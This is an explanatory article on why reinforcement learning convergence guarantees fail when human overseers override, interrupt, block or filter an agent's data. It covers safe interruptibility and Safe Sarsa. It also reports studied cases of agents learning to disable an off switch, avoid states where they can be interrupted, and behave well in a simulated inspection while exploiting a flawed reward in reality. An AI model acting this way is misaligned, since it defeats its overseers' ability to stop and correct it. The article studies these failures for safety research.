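# Why reinforcement learning convergence guarantees can fail when human oversight shapes the data

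## What convergence theorems promise and how an overseer enters the data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, moves to a new situation, and revises its estimates of how good its actions are. Since the early 1990s, researchers have proved convergence theorems for several of the algorithms that revise these estimates. A convergence theorem guarantees that the estimates approach the correct values as the agent gains experience, provided the experience meets certain conditions.

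In the textbook setting, the experience comes only from the agent and its environment, but real systems often involve a person as well. An operator may take control of a robot, an engineer may throw out runs that went badly, or a reviewer may decide which results earn a reward. These people usually have good reasons, but they also change the data the agent learns from, sometimes in ways that break a condition of the theorem, so its guarantee no longer applies. The estimates often still converge, but to the solution of a different problem from the one intended.

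### States, actions and values

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The reward and the next state may be random, but their probabilities depend only on s and a, not on earlier events or the time step. The theorems below concern finite MDPs, which have finitely many states and actions.

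A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The behaviour policy is the rule that generates the actions in the data, including any the overseer chooses. The target policy is the rule whose value the algorithm is meant to learn. The two policies often differ when an overseer is present.

Later rewards are discounted, so a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The action value, or Q-value, of a state-action pair is the expected discounted reward from taking that action in that state and following a given policy afterwards. The optimal action values, written Q∗, are the Q-values when that policy is the best possible one. Watkins and Dayan (1992) noted in *Q-Learning* that a task may have several optimal policies but only one Q∗.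 An agent that has Q∗ needs no further planning because it can pick the action with the highest value in its current state.

The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q∗(s′, b)

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, the sum runs over all next states, and max_b takes the highest value among the actions b available in s′. The value of an action is its expected reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from then on.

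The right-hand side also works as a recipe that turns any table of guesses into a new table. Q∗ is its fixed point, the one set of values that it leaves unchanged. The recipe is a contraction, which means that it always brings the table closer to the fixed point. If the worst entry in the table is off by 10, the worst entry in the new table is off by at most 10γ, because errors enter only through the value of the next state, which γ scales down, and neither averaging over next states nor taking a maximum can make the worst error larger. Repeating the recipe therefore converges to Q∗ from any starting table. But *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) points out that a learning agent cannot run the recipe, because it does not know the rewards and transition probabilities in advance.

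### Two updates that learn from samples

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, replaces the unknown average with whatever the agent has just observed. After seeing that action a in state s produced reward r and next state s′, the agent changes one entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new target in square brackets. Sarsa, whose name spells out the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses almost the same rule:

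Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here a′ is the action that the behaviour policy takes in s′. Q-learning instead uses the estimated value of the best next action, whether or not the behaviour policy takes it. This makes it an off-policy method, which can learn the value of one policy while another collects the data. Sarsa is an on-policy method and learns the value of the policy that collects the data, including the effects of that policy's mistakes.

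*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives a small example of the difference. In its three-state task, with γ = 0.9, moving right from the middle state is better for an agent that never experiments (a value of 75.8 against 74.9). However, moving right leads towards a state with one heavily penalized action. An agent that experiments half the time will sometimes take that action by accident, which makes moving left slightly better (58.8 against 58.6). Both comparisons are correct because they evaluate different policies in the same environment. The same distinction applies whenever an overseer supplies some of the actions.

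### The classical theorem and why it holds

Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning estimates converge to Q∗ with probability 1 for every state-action pair. Their theorem assumes a finite MDP, bounded rewards, a table with a separate entry for each pair, infinitely many trials of each pair, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate.

Watkins and Dayan's proof used an imaginary card game. Each card records one experience, and the cards are stacked in order. The player searches down from the top for a card that matches the current state and action, then flips a coin that comes up heads with probability equal to that card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and moves to the next state written there. On tails, the player keeps searching. Watkins and Dayan showed that the best achievable scores in this game are exactly the Q-learning estimates. As the deck grows,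 the odds in the game approach those in the real environment, so the estimates approach Q∗. The argument relies on the cards being an unbiased record. If someone removed cards because of what was written on them, the game would approach a different environment, and the estimates would approach the optimal values for that environment instead.

Two more proofs soon followed. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, memo 1993, journal article 1994) and *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) both tied Q-learning to stochastic approximation, the general theory of solving equations from noisy measurements. Their proofs bring out two ingredients.

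Convergence proofs rely partly on contraction. Jaakkola and colleagues explained that the sampled target is an unbiased estimate of the Bellman update because the environment draws the next state with the correct probabilities. Suppose no entry in the table is off by more than 10 and γ = 0.9. The targets are then off by at most 9 on average, so the entries move to within roughly 9 of their true values. Once they are all that close, the targets are off by at most 8.1 on average, and so on. Tsitsiklis's proof follows this pattern, with a little slack at each stage for noise.

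Convergence also relies on averaging, because any single target may be far from its mean. If the step size on the nth visit to a state-action pair is 1/n, the estimate is the average of all the targets so far, and chance errors tend to cancel. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, split the error of Q-learning into what remains of the initial guess, which the contraction gradually removes, and accumulated noise, which shrinking step sizes average out.

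Singh and colleagues proved the corresponding result for Sarsa. Because Sarsa learns the value of the policy that collects the data, it can reach Q∗ only if that policy becomes optimal. Their proof requires a behaviour policy that is "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. Such a policy tries every action infinitely often in every state that it keeps visiting, but in the limit it chooses the action with the highest estimated value. One such policy acts at random with probability c/n on the nth visit to a state, where c is between 0 and 1. That probability goes to zero, but the sum of 1/n over all visits is infinite, so random trials never stop. Singh and colleagues also studied a class of policies that keep exploring by ranking actions by estimated value and choosing each rank at a fixed rate. With these policies, Sarsa still converges, but to the best values attainable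 by an agent that must keep exploring at those rates.

These theorems describe the limit and do not bound the error after, for example, a million steps. Convergence of the Q-learning table also does not mean that the agent behaves well while it learns, since the data may come from an agent acting entirely at random. A nearly correct table does, however, give a nearly optimal policy. Belomestny and colleagues showed that the loss from acting greedily on a table is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the table's largest error. At γ = 0.9 that factor is 18, so the error may have to be very small to guarantee a nearly optimal policy.

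### The conditions one at a time

The Bellman equation assumes the Markov condition that next states and rewards depend only on the current state and action. If the reward for the same action in the same state also depends on the month, or on something the operator can see but the agent cannot, the table has no separate entries for the different cases. There may then be no single Q∗ for the estimates to approach.

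Coverage describes how well the data include the states and actions that matter. The classical theorems require every state-action pair to occur infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan called this the most important condition implicit in their theorem and observed that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. To meet this condition, the agent must always be able to return to each state, or someone must put it there. The experiences need not form one continuous run, so an operator may stop the agent and restart it elsewhere without invalidating the Q-learning guarantee, provided that each recorded transition is genuine and every pair continues to be visited.

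Convergence also requires that nobody drop a transition because of its outcome. This requirement is easy to overlook because nobody would do that in the textbook setting. Tsitsiklis made explicit that the choice of which entry to update may depend on everything that has happened so far, but must be made before the new reward and next state are known. An engineer may decide in advance to ignore every tenth trial. If the engineer instead ignores the trials that ended badly, the remaining ones no longer have the right average, and collecting more data does not fix this.

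Step sizes must shrink, but not too fast. For each state-action pair, they must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The first requirement lets the estimate reach the target however far away it starts, and the second lets the noise die down. Steps of 1/n satisfy both. A constant step of 0.1 fails the second requirement, so the estimate keeps fluctuating. Steps of 1/n² fail the first, so the estimate can stop short of the target. Because a pair's estimate is updated only when the agent tries that pair, the first requirement also implies that the agent tries every pair infinitely often.

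The last condition is that the values are stored in a table, where changing one entry does not change the others. Watkins had already shown in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations. Most modern systems use neural networks, where one update shifts many values at once, and the mix of data matters in ways these theorems do not address.

These conditions allow the behaviour policy to change during learning, provided the environment stays the same. The agent may explore wildly at first and cautiously later, or follow its latest estimates. According to Tsitsiklis, the original proof by Watkins and Dayan implicitly fixed the pattern of updates in advance and so did not cover exploration that responds to experience, but his own proof did. His proof also does not require state-action pairs to occur with well-defined long-run frequencies.

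Finite-time bounds, which limit the error after a given number of steps, usually need stronger assumptions. Nanda and Chen found that most of them assume a stationary behaviour policy, although practitioners nearly always use a changing one. Zhang (2025) made the same assumption in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, which checks the convergence of Q-learning line by line in the proof assistant Lean. The proof covers a fixed policy under which the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other and does not move through them in a rigid cycle. Zhang left Sarsa and changing policies for later, expecting them to need major changes to the framework. So whether "the convergence of Q-learning" supports a claim about a system with an overseer depends on which result is cited.

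### Five ways an overseer enters the data

An overseer can override the agent's action with their own, or block it and leave the agent to do something else. The overseer can also delete or shorten recorded episodes afterward, choose which outcomes get a reward, or change standards over time, so that the same conduct is rewarded at first and penalized later. Overriding and blocking change what happens, while the other three interventions change how the agent's data records it. In each case, an intervention rule, known or unknown, determines when the overseer acts.

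Orseau and Armstrong described a simple case in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). A warehouse robot can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in, which is more important and has a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a human shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, for a reward of 0. If a whole trip is treated as one decision, either choice leaves the robot inside and ready for the next job, so the choices differ only in their immediate rewards. Fetching then appears to be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort.

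If the log records only a fetching attempt followed by a reward of 1 or 0, every condition for convergence holds. The rain comes at a steady rate and the human always responds in the same way, so the reward still depends only on the state and the action. Q-learning still converges to the correct values for an environment that includes the human, but the designers wanted the values for an environment without one. Orseau and Armstrong say that the agent treats the interventions as part of the task, when they should be external to it. Their remedy was to treat the shutdown as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, an override in the sense above. This has different consequences for Q-learning and Sarsa.

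Small changes to the story illustrate the other kinds of oversight. Suppose the human locks the door and the robot never goes out. The estimate for fetching then stays at the value the programmer first set. If that value was zero, a robot that simply follows its estimates will keep sorting even after someone unlocks the door. If it was very high, the robot will keep heading for the door as long as the door stays locked.

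Suppose an engineer deletes the rainy trips. The estimated value of fetching is then 1, as the designers intended, but only because rain doesn't affect how well the robot carries boxes. Suppose instead that the robot drops the box on half its dry trips, for a reward of 0, and the engineer deletes those runs as useless. The estimate is again 1, but the true value is 0.5, so the robot goes outside when it should be sorting. Orseau and Armstrong warned in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias.

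Even without rain, if a supervisor watches only half of the trips and the log shows 0 for the rest, fetching again looks worth 0.5. Changing standards cause errors more slowly. Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for each box over the first 1,000 trips, then decides that boxes are worth only 0.5. If the robot uses steps of 1/n and considers only the immediate reward, its estimate is the average over all trips, old and new. That average takes another 4,000 trips to fall to 0.6, and until then the robot still prefers fetching, which the supervisor now ranks below sorting. If the standard keeps changing, the estimate may never catch up.

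The table below lists each condition with the results that rely on it and the oversight most likely to break it. The classical Q-learning theorem does not require two of these conditions.

| Condition | Theorems that need it | Oversight that threatens it |
|---|---|---|
| Next state and reward depend only on the current state and action | All of those above, for Q-learning and Sarsa | Changing standards; rewards or overrides that depend on something missing from the agent's state |
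| Every state-action pair occurs infinitely often | The Q-learning theorems of Watkins and Dayan, Jaakkola and colleagues and Tsitsiklis; the Sarsa theorem of Singh and colleagues | Blocking; overriding that always replaces the same action |
| Nobody drops a transition because of its outcome | All of those above; explicit in Tsitsiklis | Deleting; recording rewards only for some outcomes |
| Step sizes add up to infinity and their squares do not | The same Q-learning and Sarsa theorems | Blocking and deleting, which can leave a pair with too few updates; changing standards, which give designers a reason to keep steps large |
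| A table stores each value separately | All of those above | None directly, though with a neural network any oversight that shifts the mix of data can matter |
| Behaviour policy becomes greedy in the limit | Convergence of Sarsa to Q∗, by Singh and colleagues | Overriding that does not fade away |
| Behaviour policy stays the same throughout | Most finite-time bounds; the machine-checked proof by Zhang | Overriding or blocking under an intervention rule that changes over time |

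## When the overseer replaces the agent's actions

The warehouse robot learned to stay inside because its log left out the human who carried the robot in from the rain. Suppose the log has a separate state for being outside and records shutting down as an action the robot took there. That state then has separate entries for carrying a box in, with a reward of 1, and shutting down, with a reward of 0, so rain no longer lowers the estimate for carrying boxes.

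The value the robot learns for going outside now depends on its algorithm. Q-learning uses the higher of the two entries, however often the human forces the other action. Sarsa uses the entry for the action actually taken, which is the shutdown half the time. Both algorithms still converge, but only Q-learning converges to the values the designers wanted.

### Interruption schemes and safe interruptibility

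Orseau and Armstrong, who call overrides interruptions, described them with three parts. An initiation function I gives the probability that the current situation calls for an interruption. An interruption policy, π_INT, chooses the actions during the interruption. A number θ between 0 and 1 scales the probability down, so that an interruption occurs with probability θ × I. If the agent's own policy is π, which they call the base policy, the behaviour policy is

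θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

I and θ are both part of the agent's design. They describe how likely a press of the stop button is to take effect, not how often a human presses it. If the button always worked, the agent might never try some actions, so θ starts below 1 and rises towards 1 slowly enough for exploration to continue.

A base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some schedule of this kind makes the base policy optimal in the limit. Optimality is judged by comparing the value of following the base policy with the value of following the best possible policy, starting from any point the agent has reached with interruptions and assuming no more occur. The strong version of the definition requires the difference between these values to go to zero, while the weak version requires only its average over time to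 do so, which allows occasional lapses. Orseau and Armstrong proved the weak version for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, which goes far beyond finite MDPs.

A safely interruptible agent therefore acts as if it will never be interrupted again, even when θ is close to 1 and interruption is likely. This can prevent it from earning the most reward, as Orseau and Armstrong showed using a task with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. Action a earns 1 in either state. In the first state, a leads to the second state, while action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, an interruption forces action b, which earns 0 there.

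Without interruptions, the best policy always chooses a, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If an interruption occurs in the second state with probability θ, the second reward averages only 1 − θ. Later rewards add at most 0.5, so the policy is worth at most 1 + 0.5(1 − θ) + 0.5 = 2 − θ/2, which is 1.75 at θ = 0.5 and 1.5 at θ = 1. Choosing b in the first state forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Once θ reaches 0.5, an agent that maximizes its actual reward will therefore stay out of the state where someone can interrupt it. At every step, its policy's value is 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum of 2.

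### Why Q-learning reaches the uninterrupted optimum and Sarsa does not

An override can change which action the agent executes, and so which entry Q-learning updates. But the probabilities of the reward and the next state, given the executed action, are the same whoever chose it. The target also includes the highest estimate in the next state, regardless of which action the agent takes there, so a second override would not affect the target either. On average, the target is still the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for a world without overrides. Under the classical conditions, the estimates therefore converge to Q∗. A base policy that becomes greedy then becomes optimal, which makes it safely interruptible in the strong sense.

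This argument requires the log to record the actions that were executed. If it records the agent's proposed action instead, the results of the forced action are attributed to the proposed one, and the overseer becomes part of the environment again.

In Sarsa's target, the interruption policy chooses the next action with probability θ I(s′). As exploration fades, the estimates approach the fixed point of

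Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ θ I(s′) Q_INT(s′) + (1 − θ I(s′)) max_b Q(s′, b) ]

where Q_INT(s′) is the average estimate in s′ over the actions of the interruption policy. This recipe is still a contraction, so Sarsa converges, but to values that include the interruptions. In the two-state task, its base policy ends up choosing b in the first state. Orseau and Armstrong concluded that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense.

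Their repair, Safe Sarsa, changes only the next action in the target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π(· | s′)

The algorithm draws a′ from the base policy whether or not the agent then executes it. This adds no work, since the update only looks up an entry in the table. Interruptions no longer affect the target, and the estimates converge to Q∗ as the base policy becomes greedy.

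The two kinds of target also differ when the overseer reacts to past events, as people seem to do. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. The participants tended to take over when progress had stalled for a while, not in response to a single bad action. Orseau and Armstrong noted that this dependence on history does not break the Markov condition, because it affects the policy and not the environment. That is enough to preserve the convergence guarantees for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa. But ordinary Sarsa estimates what will happen under the overseer, which now depends on how long the robot has been stuck, and a table with one entry per state and action cannot represent that.

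### Overrides that depend on the whole policy

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalized the interruption scheme. Their modified-action MDP adds to an ordinary MDP a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Because the function can depend on the entire policy, not just on what the policy recommends in s, it can describe an overseer who tests the agent in simulation before letting it act, or who inspects its neural network. It can also describe a worn motor. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy.

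In an ordinary MDP, three objectives lead to the same optimal policies. Reward maximization means finding the policy with the highest total reward, without considering the individual steps that produce it. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variants of a policy and moving towards those that score well. Bellman optimality, the basis of Q-learning, requires values that satisfy the Bellman equation. The policy-value objective, the basis of Sarsa, requires a policy that is greedy with respect to its own action values.

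Once someone can modify the agent's actions, these objectives lead to different policies. The third also becomes ambiguous, because the next action in the target can come from either the virtual or the empirical policy. Langlois and Everitt call the resulting algorithms Virtual Sarsa, which extends the idea of Safe Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa, which is ordinary Sarsa. They also distinguish two ways an agent might work around its overseer. It can steer towards states where the overseer interferes less, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can adopt a policy that doesn't trigger an override, for example by looking harmless under inspection.

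| Objective | Algorithm | Overrides that the solution takes into account | Reason to steer away from oversight | Reason to shape the policy to pass inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | All | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | None | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | None | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Later ones, but not one on the current action | Yes | No |

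Empirical Sarsa gives a mixed result because its values account for future overrides, but it chooses the current action as if the overseer will not override it.

Langlois and Everitt's general convergence theorem covers any table-based algorithm whose target is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a selection rule picks a′ and may depend on the current estimates. If the selection rule converges to a limiting rule, the step sizes shrink in the usual way, and the limiting rule has a fixed point, then the estimates converge to that fixed point with probability 1. For Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, the fixed point is Q∗ for the task without overrides.

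Empirical Sarsa may not have a fixed point. Langlois and Everitt proved this with a task that has one decision state, three actions and γ = 0.9. Action 1 ends the episode with a reward of 2, and action 2 ends it with a reward of −2. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same choice. The overseer steps in only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty, and then forces action 2.

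No policy in this example is greedy with respect to its own values. Suppose the policy chooses action 1. Taking action 3 once and then action 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which is more than the 2 from action 1, so a greedy policy switches to action 3. The overseer then forces action 2 on the next step, so action 3 is worth only 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and a greedy policy switches back to action 1. If the policy mixes the two actions, choosing action 3 with any probability below 1, action 3 is still worth more than 2, so a greedy policy always chooses it.

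The problem may not show up during training. An agent that explores never chooses action 3 with certainty, so the overseer never steps in. As exploration decreases, the value of action 3 rises towards 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If someone then switches exploration off, the overseer forces action 2 and the agent earns −2.

There can also be more than one fixed point, although the theorem states that any fixed point is unique. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or move, with no immediate reward, to a second state where one action earns 2 and the other earns 0. If the agent's policy favours moving, the overseer picks the good action 90% of the time. Otherwise, the overseer picks the bad action 90% of the time. With γ = 0.9, moving is worth 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 in the first case and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 in the second. Moving is therefore better than the sure reward if the policy favours it and worse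 if it doesn't, so both policies are fixed points. Chance outcomes in the first few trials can determine which one Empirical Sarsa approaches.

The published proof does not account for this because it compares the current estimates with the fixed point as if both led to the same choice of next action. This error does not matter when the selection rule takes a maximum, or when the chance of an override depends only on the state, so the results for Q-learning, for Virtual Sarsa and for Sarsa under Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions still hold. But when the overseer's decision to override depends on the whole policy, Empirical Sarsa needs a further condition to guarantee convergence.

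### What the algorithms learned in experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested the theory on a task called Simulation-Oversight, in which the agent chooses between doing a job in simulation and doing it in reality. 10% of the time, it ends up in the one it didn't choose. In simulation, completing the job earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Aborting earns −3 in either case. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation and forces it to abort if the simulated agent exploits the flaw.

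They trained each algorithm in 100 independent runs of 10 million steps, and all runs of the same algorithm ended with the same policy. The last column below follows from the payoffs.

| Algorithm | Place chosen | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Expected reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
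| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that went to reality and completed the job in both places would earn 1.8. Because of how the program broke ties, Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa began with this intended behaviour, but they then learned to do worse. Evolution strategies needed far more data but found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in simulation and exploits the flawed reward in reality. Langlois and Everitt argued that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because their failures show the overseer that the reward is flawed. This is a good argument in a test environment, where a forced abort does little harm.

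Two other tasks, which Jan Leike and colleagues introduced in 2017, show that ignoring overrides can be good or bad. In the first, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal, and a supervisor may stop it unless it first presses a button that disables the off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the button alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to press it. Virtual Sarsa's result was less stable, with individual runs moving between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attributed this to a constant step size.

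In the second task, the agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal for a small reward, but afterwards random moves replace its chosen action 90% of the time. This time Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa wrongly drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms avoided it. Q-learning treats the random moves as another kind of override.

A designer can get the right behaviour in both tasks by choosing what to log. If the log records executed actions for the off switch but intended actions for the whisky, Q-learning will ignore the supervisor and still learn that drinking is harmful. This requires the change to the action to depend only on the state and what the policy recommends there, so it would not work in Simulation-Oversight, where the supervisor judges what the policy does elsewhere.

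Leike and colleagues had also seen Sarsa adapt to such changes while Q-learning ignored them, and suggested that this was because Sarsa learns on-policy. Langlois and Everitt rejected this explanation for two reasons. Virtual Sarsa takes its next action from the agent's current policy, as an on-policy method does, but learns the same values as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy, but they learned different policies in Simulation-Oversight.

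The first reason depends partly on how the behaviour policy is defined. If it includes the overseer's choices, Virtual Sarsa is off-policy, because it does not learn the value of the policy that collects the data. The second reason holds under either definition. To predict what an algorithm will learn, we need to know which objective it optimizes and, for a table-based method, where the next action in its target comes from.

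### Policy-gradient methods

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether their results extend to methods that adjust a policy directly. A policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters so that an action becomes more likely when it turns out better than expected. Many versions also train a critic, which estimates the expected return.

*Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation* (2018) pointed out that overrides violate the standard update's assumption that the policy being trained chose the actions. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, on a one-step task with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where the action modification favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two better actions and received an average reward of −0.54, compared with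 −0.46 for Q-learning, which always chose the best action, and 0.55 for evolution strategies. Langlois and Everitt did not work out what REINFORCE converges to in general.

The usual solution is to leave overridden steps out of the policy update, which has a mathematical basis when the decision to override depends only on the state. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) derives this rule by differentiating the combined policy of the agent and its supervisor. On an overridden step, the agent's parameters have no effect on the action, so the step contributes nothing to the gradient. *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization* (Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano, 2024) had already extended policy-gradient theory to a similar case, in which a known stable controller takes over to keep network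 queues from growing without limit.

Leaving out these steps stops the agent from taking credit or blame for the overseer's actions, but overrides still affect what it learns, because the remaining steps count the rewards that follow later overrides. In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state task with θ = 1, the update would skip the forced action in the second state. But in the first state, action a would still look worse than b because of what happens next, so the agent would learn to avoid the second state, just as it does with ordinary Sarsa.

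Two systems from late 2026 differ on this point. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone whose policy update skips overridden steps. Its critic learns from all steps, including the overridden ones, so the drone could in principle learn to avoid situations that lead to overrides. They did not test this because they were studying how well the drone flies after it regains control.

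Teegavarapu and colleagues, as in Safe Sarsa, use a critic whose next action comes from the robot's own policy, but for a different purpose. They give the robot a bonus for transitions in which a human corrects it, so that it explores in the direction of the corrections. With a single critic, the bonus would spread back to earlier steps and reward the mistakes that made the human step in. They therefore train one critic on the task reward alone, and a second that adds the bonus to the current step but takes all later value from the first. In simulation and on real robots, this raised success rates by 10–50% over competing methods. They argue that the bonus causes no bias in the long run because it disappears as people stop intervening, but it would not disappear for a robot whose overseer always has a reason to step in.

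Convergence proofs for policy-gradient methods can also assume conditions that exclude the overrides most relevant to safety. The 2026 paper on guidance by language models proves that its method reaches the optimal policy if, in every state, the agent and supervisor together do at least as well as the agent alone. This assumption is reasonable for a supervisor who helps with the task, but it fails for one who gives up reward to prevent harm, as in the two-state task, where each interruption replaces a reward of 1 with 0. These papers narrow the question that Orseau and Armstrong left open, but none aims to prove that a policy-gradient method is safely interruptible.

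### What ignoring overrides does for safety

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through a mechanism the agent cannot tamper with. Safe interruptibility in Orseau and Armstrong's sense is narrower. It requires only that the experience of being interrupted give the agent no lasting reason to avoid interruptions, and it does not give the agent a reason to protect the off switch. If the quickest route to the goal ran over a button that disables the switch, a Q-learning agent would learn to take that route. The *Consensus* accordingly recommends override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's own reasoning.

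An agent that ignores overrides also does not learn from them. If Q∗ ranks an action highest, overrides will not change that ranking, and the agent will keep choosing the action. Designers want this when the override has nothing to do with the quality of the action, as with the rain. It is a problem when the overseer knows about a danger that the reward leaves out, because the agent then depends on the overseer to catch the same mistake every time. Ignoring overrides can also reduce the agent's reward. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which restates the modified-action MDP as a causal model, observes that ignoring how overrides work is generally suboptimal.

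An agent may keep proposing bad actions even when its training takes the overrides into account. In robotics, a safety filter often replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares treating the filter as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy, and proves that the two approaches have the same optimal values under mild assumptions. But the filter replaces many unsafe commands with the same safe one, so they earn the same reward and the agent has no reason to prefer the less dangerous ones. In the paper's drone-balancing example, a policy that treated the filter as part of the environment never learned to propose safe commands, and its commands were worse than the best safe one even after the filter corrected them.

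A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed commands. This discourages unsafe proposals, but it also makes avoiding interventions part of the goal. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) examined the extreme case in which that is the whole goal. In one example, a supervisor stops a simulated spacecraft whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. They showed that avoiding interventions is enough only if the interventions rule out nearly every bad policy. Their method also keeps the agent close to an earlier policy that already knows something about the task.

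Overrides can also cause trouble after they end, particularly for an agent with a memory. Conrad and colleagues took control of a simulated drone for 20 steps and then handed control back, so the drone's memory contained manoeuvres it had not chosen. They compared each flight with an identical one that had no override. In 48% of the pairs, the drone failed after a continuous 20-step override but succeeded without one. Splitting the same 20 steps into four short overrides lowered the figure to about 30%. Erasing the memory at handback made collisions more common, because it also erased useful information.

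In a separate comparison, giving the network information about which action it had proposed and whether someone had replaced it reduced the rate of collisions after handback from 0.15 to between 0.04 and 0.06, depending on the design. Safe Sarsa keeps overrides out of its value estimates, whereas this drone needed information about them to fly safely afterwards. A designer who wants both properties could give that information to the policy while training the critic as Safe Sarsa does, but Conrad and colleagues did not try this combination.

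## When oversight keeps actions from being tried

Q-learning is unaffected by overrides only if the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. An overseer who stops certain actions undermines that condition. If a supervisor catches a robot each time it heads for a staircase, the robot never collects any data on taking the stairs, so the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that it will learn that action's value, however long training lasts.

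The gap in the data is harmless if the robot should never take the stairs and its other estimates don't depend on what would happen on them. It is harmful if the learner overestimates the value of taking the stairs, if the stairs are the best route, or if the supervisor later goes home.

### Exploration under interruption

Agents often explore with the ε-greedy rule, choosing a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. An overseer can stop the chosen action from being executed. Langlois and Everitt pointed out that the theorem's condition applies to executed actions, so ε-greedy choice no longer guarantees enough exploration. Raising ε doesn't help if the overseer blocks an action every time the agent chooses it.

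This is why Orseau and Armstrong keep the interruption probability θ below 1. Suppose a state has m actions, every visit calls for an interruption, and the interruption always forces the same action. Consider another action that the agent currently rates poorly. The agent executes it on the nth visit only if the interruption fails, which has probability 1 − θ, and the agent also happens to pick it at random, which has probability ε/m. In their schedule, ε = c/√n and 1 − θ = c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The chance of a trial on the nth visit is then

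(1/m) × (c/√n) × (c′/√n) = cc′/(mn)

These chances shrink to zero but add up to infinity, as with the c/n exploration rule of Singh and colleagues, so the trials never stop. If the agent can also get from any state to any other, the trials continue forever in every state of the MDP.

If the chance of escaping interruption shrinks as c′/n while ε stays at c/√n, the chance of a trial becomes cc′/(mn^1.5). The sum of 1/n^1.5 over all visits is finite, about 2.6, so the trials eventually stop and any error left in the estimate is never corrected. If interruption is certain from the start, there are no trials.

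The table shows what these schedules imply for two actions with c = c′ = 1. All counts are expected values.

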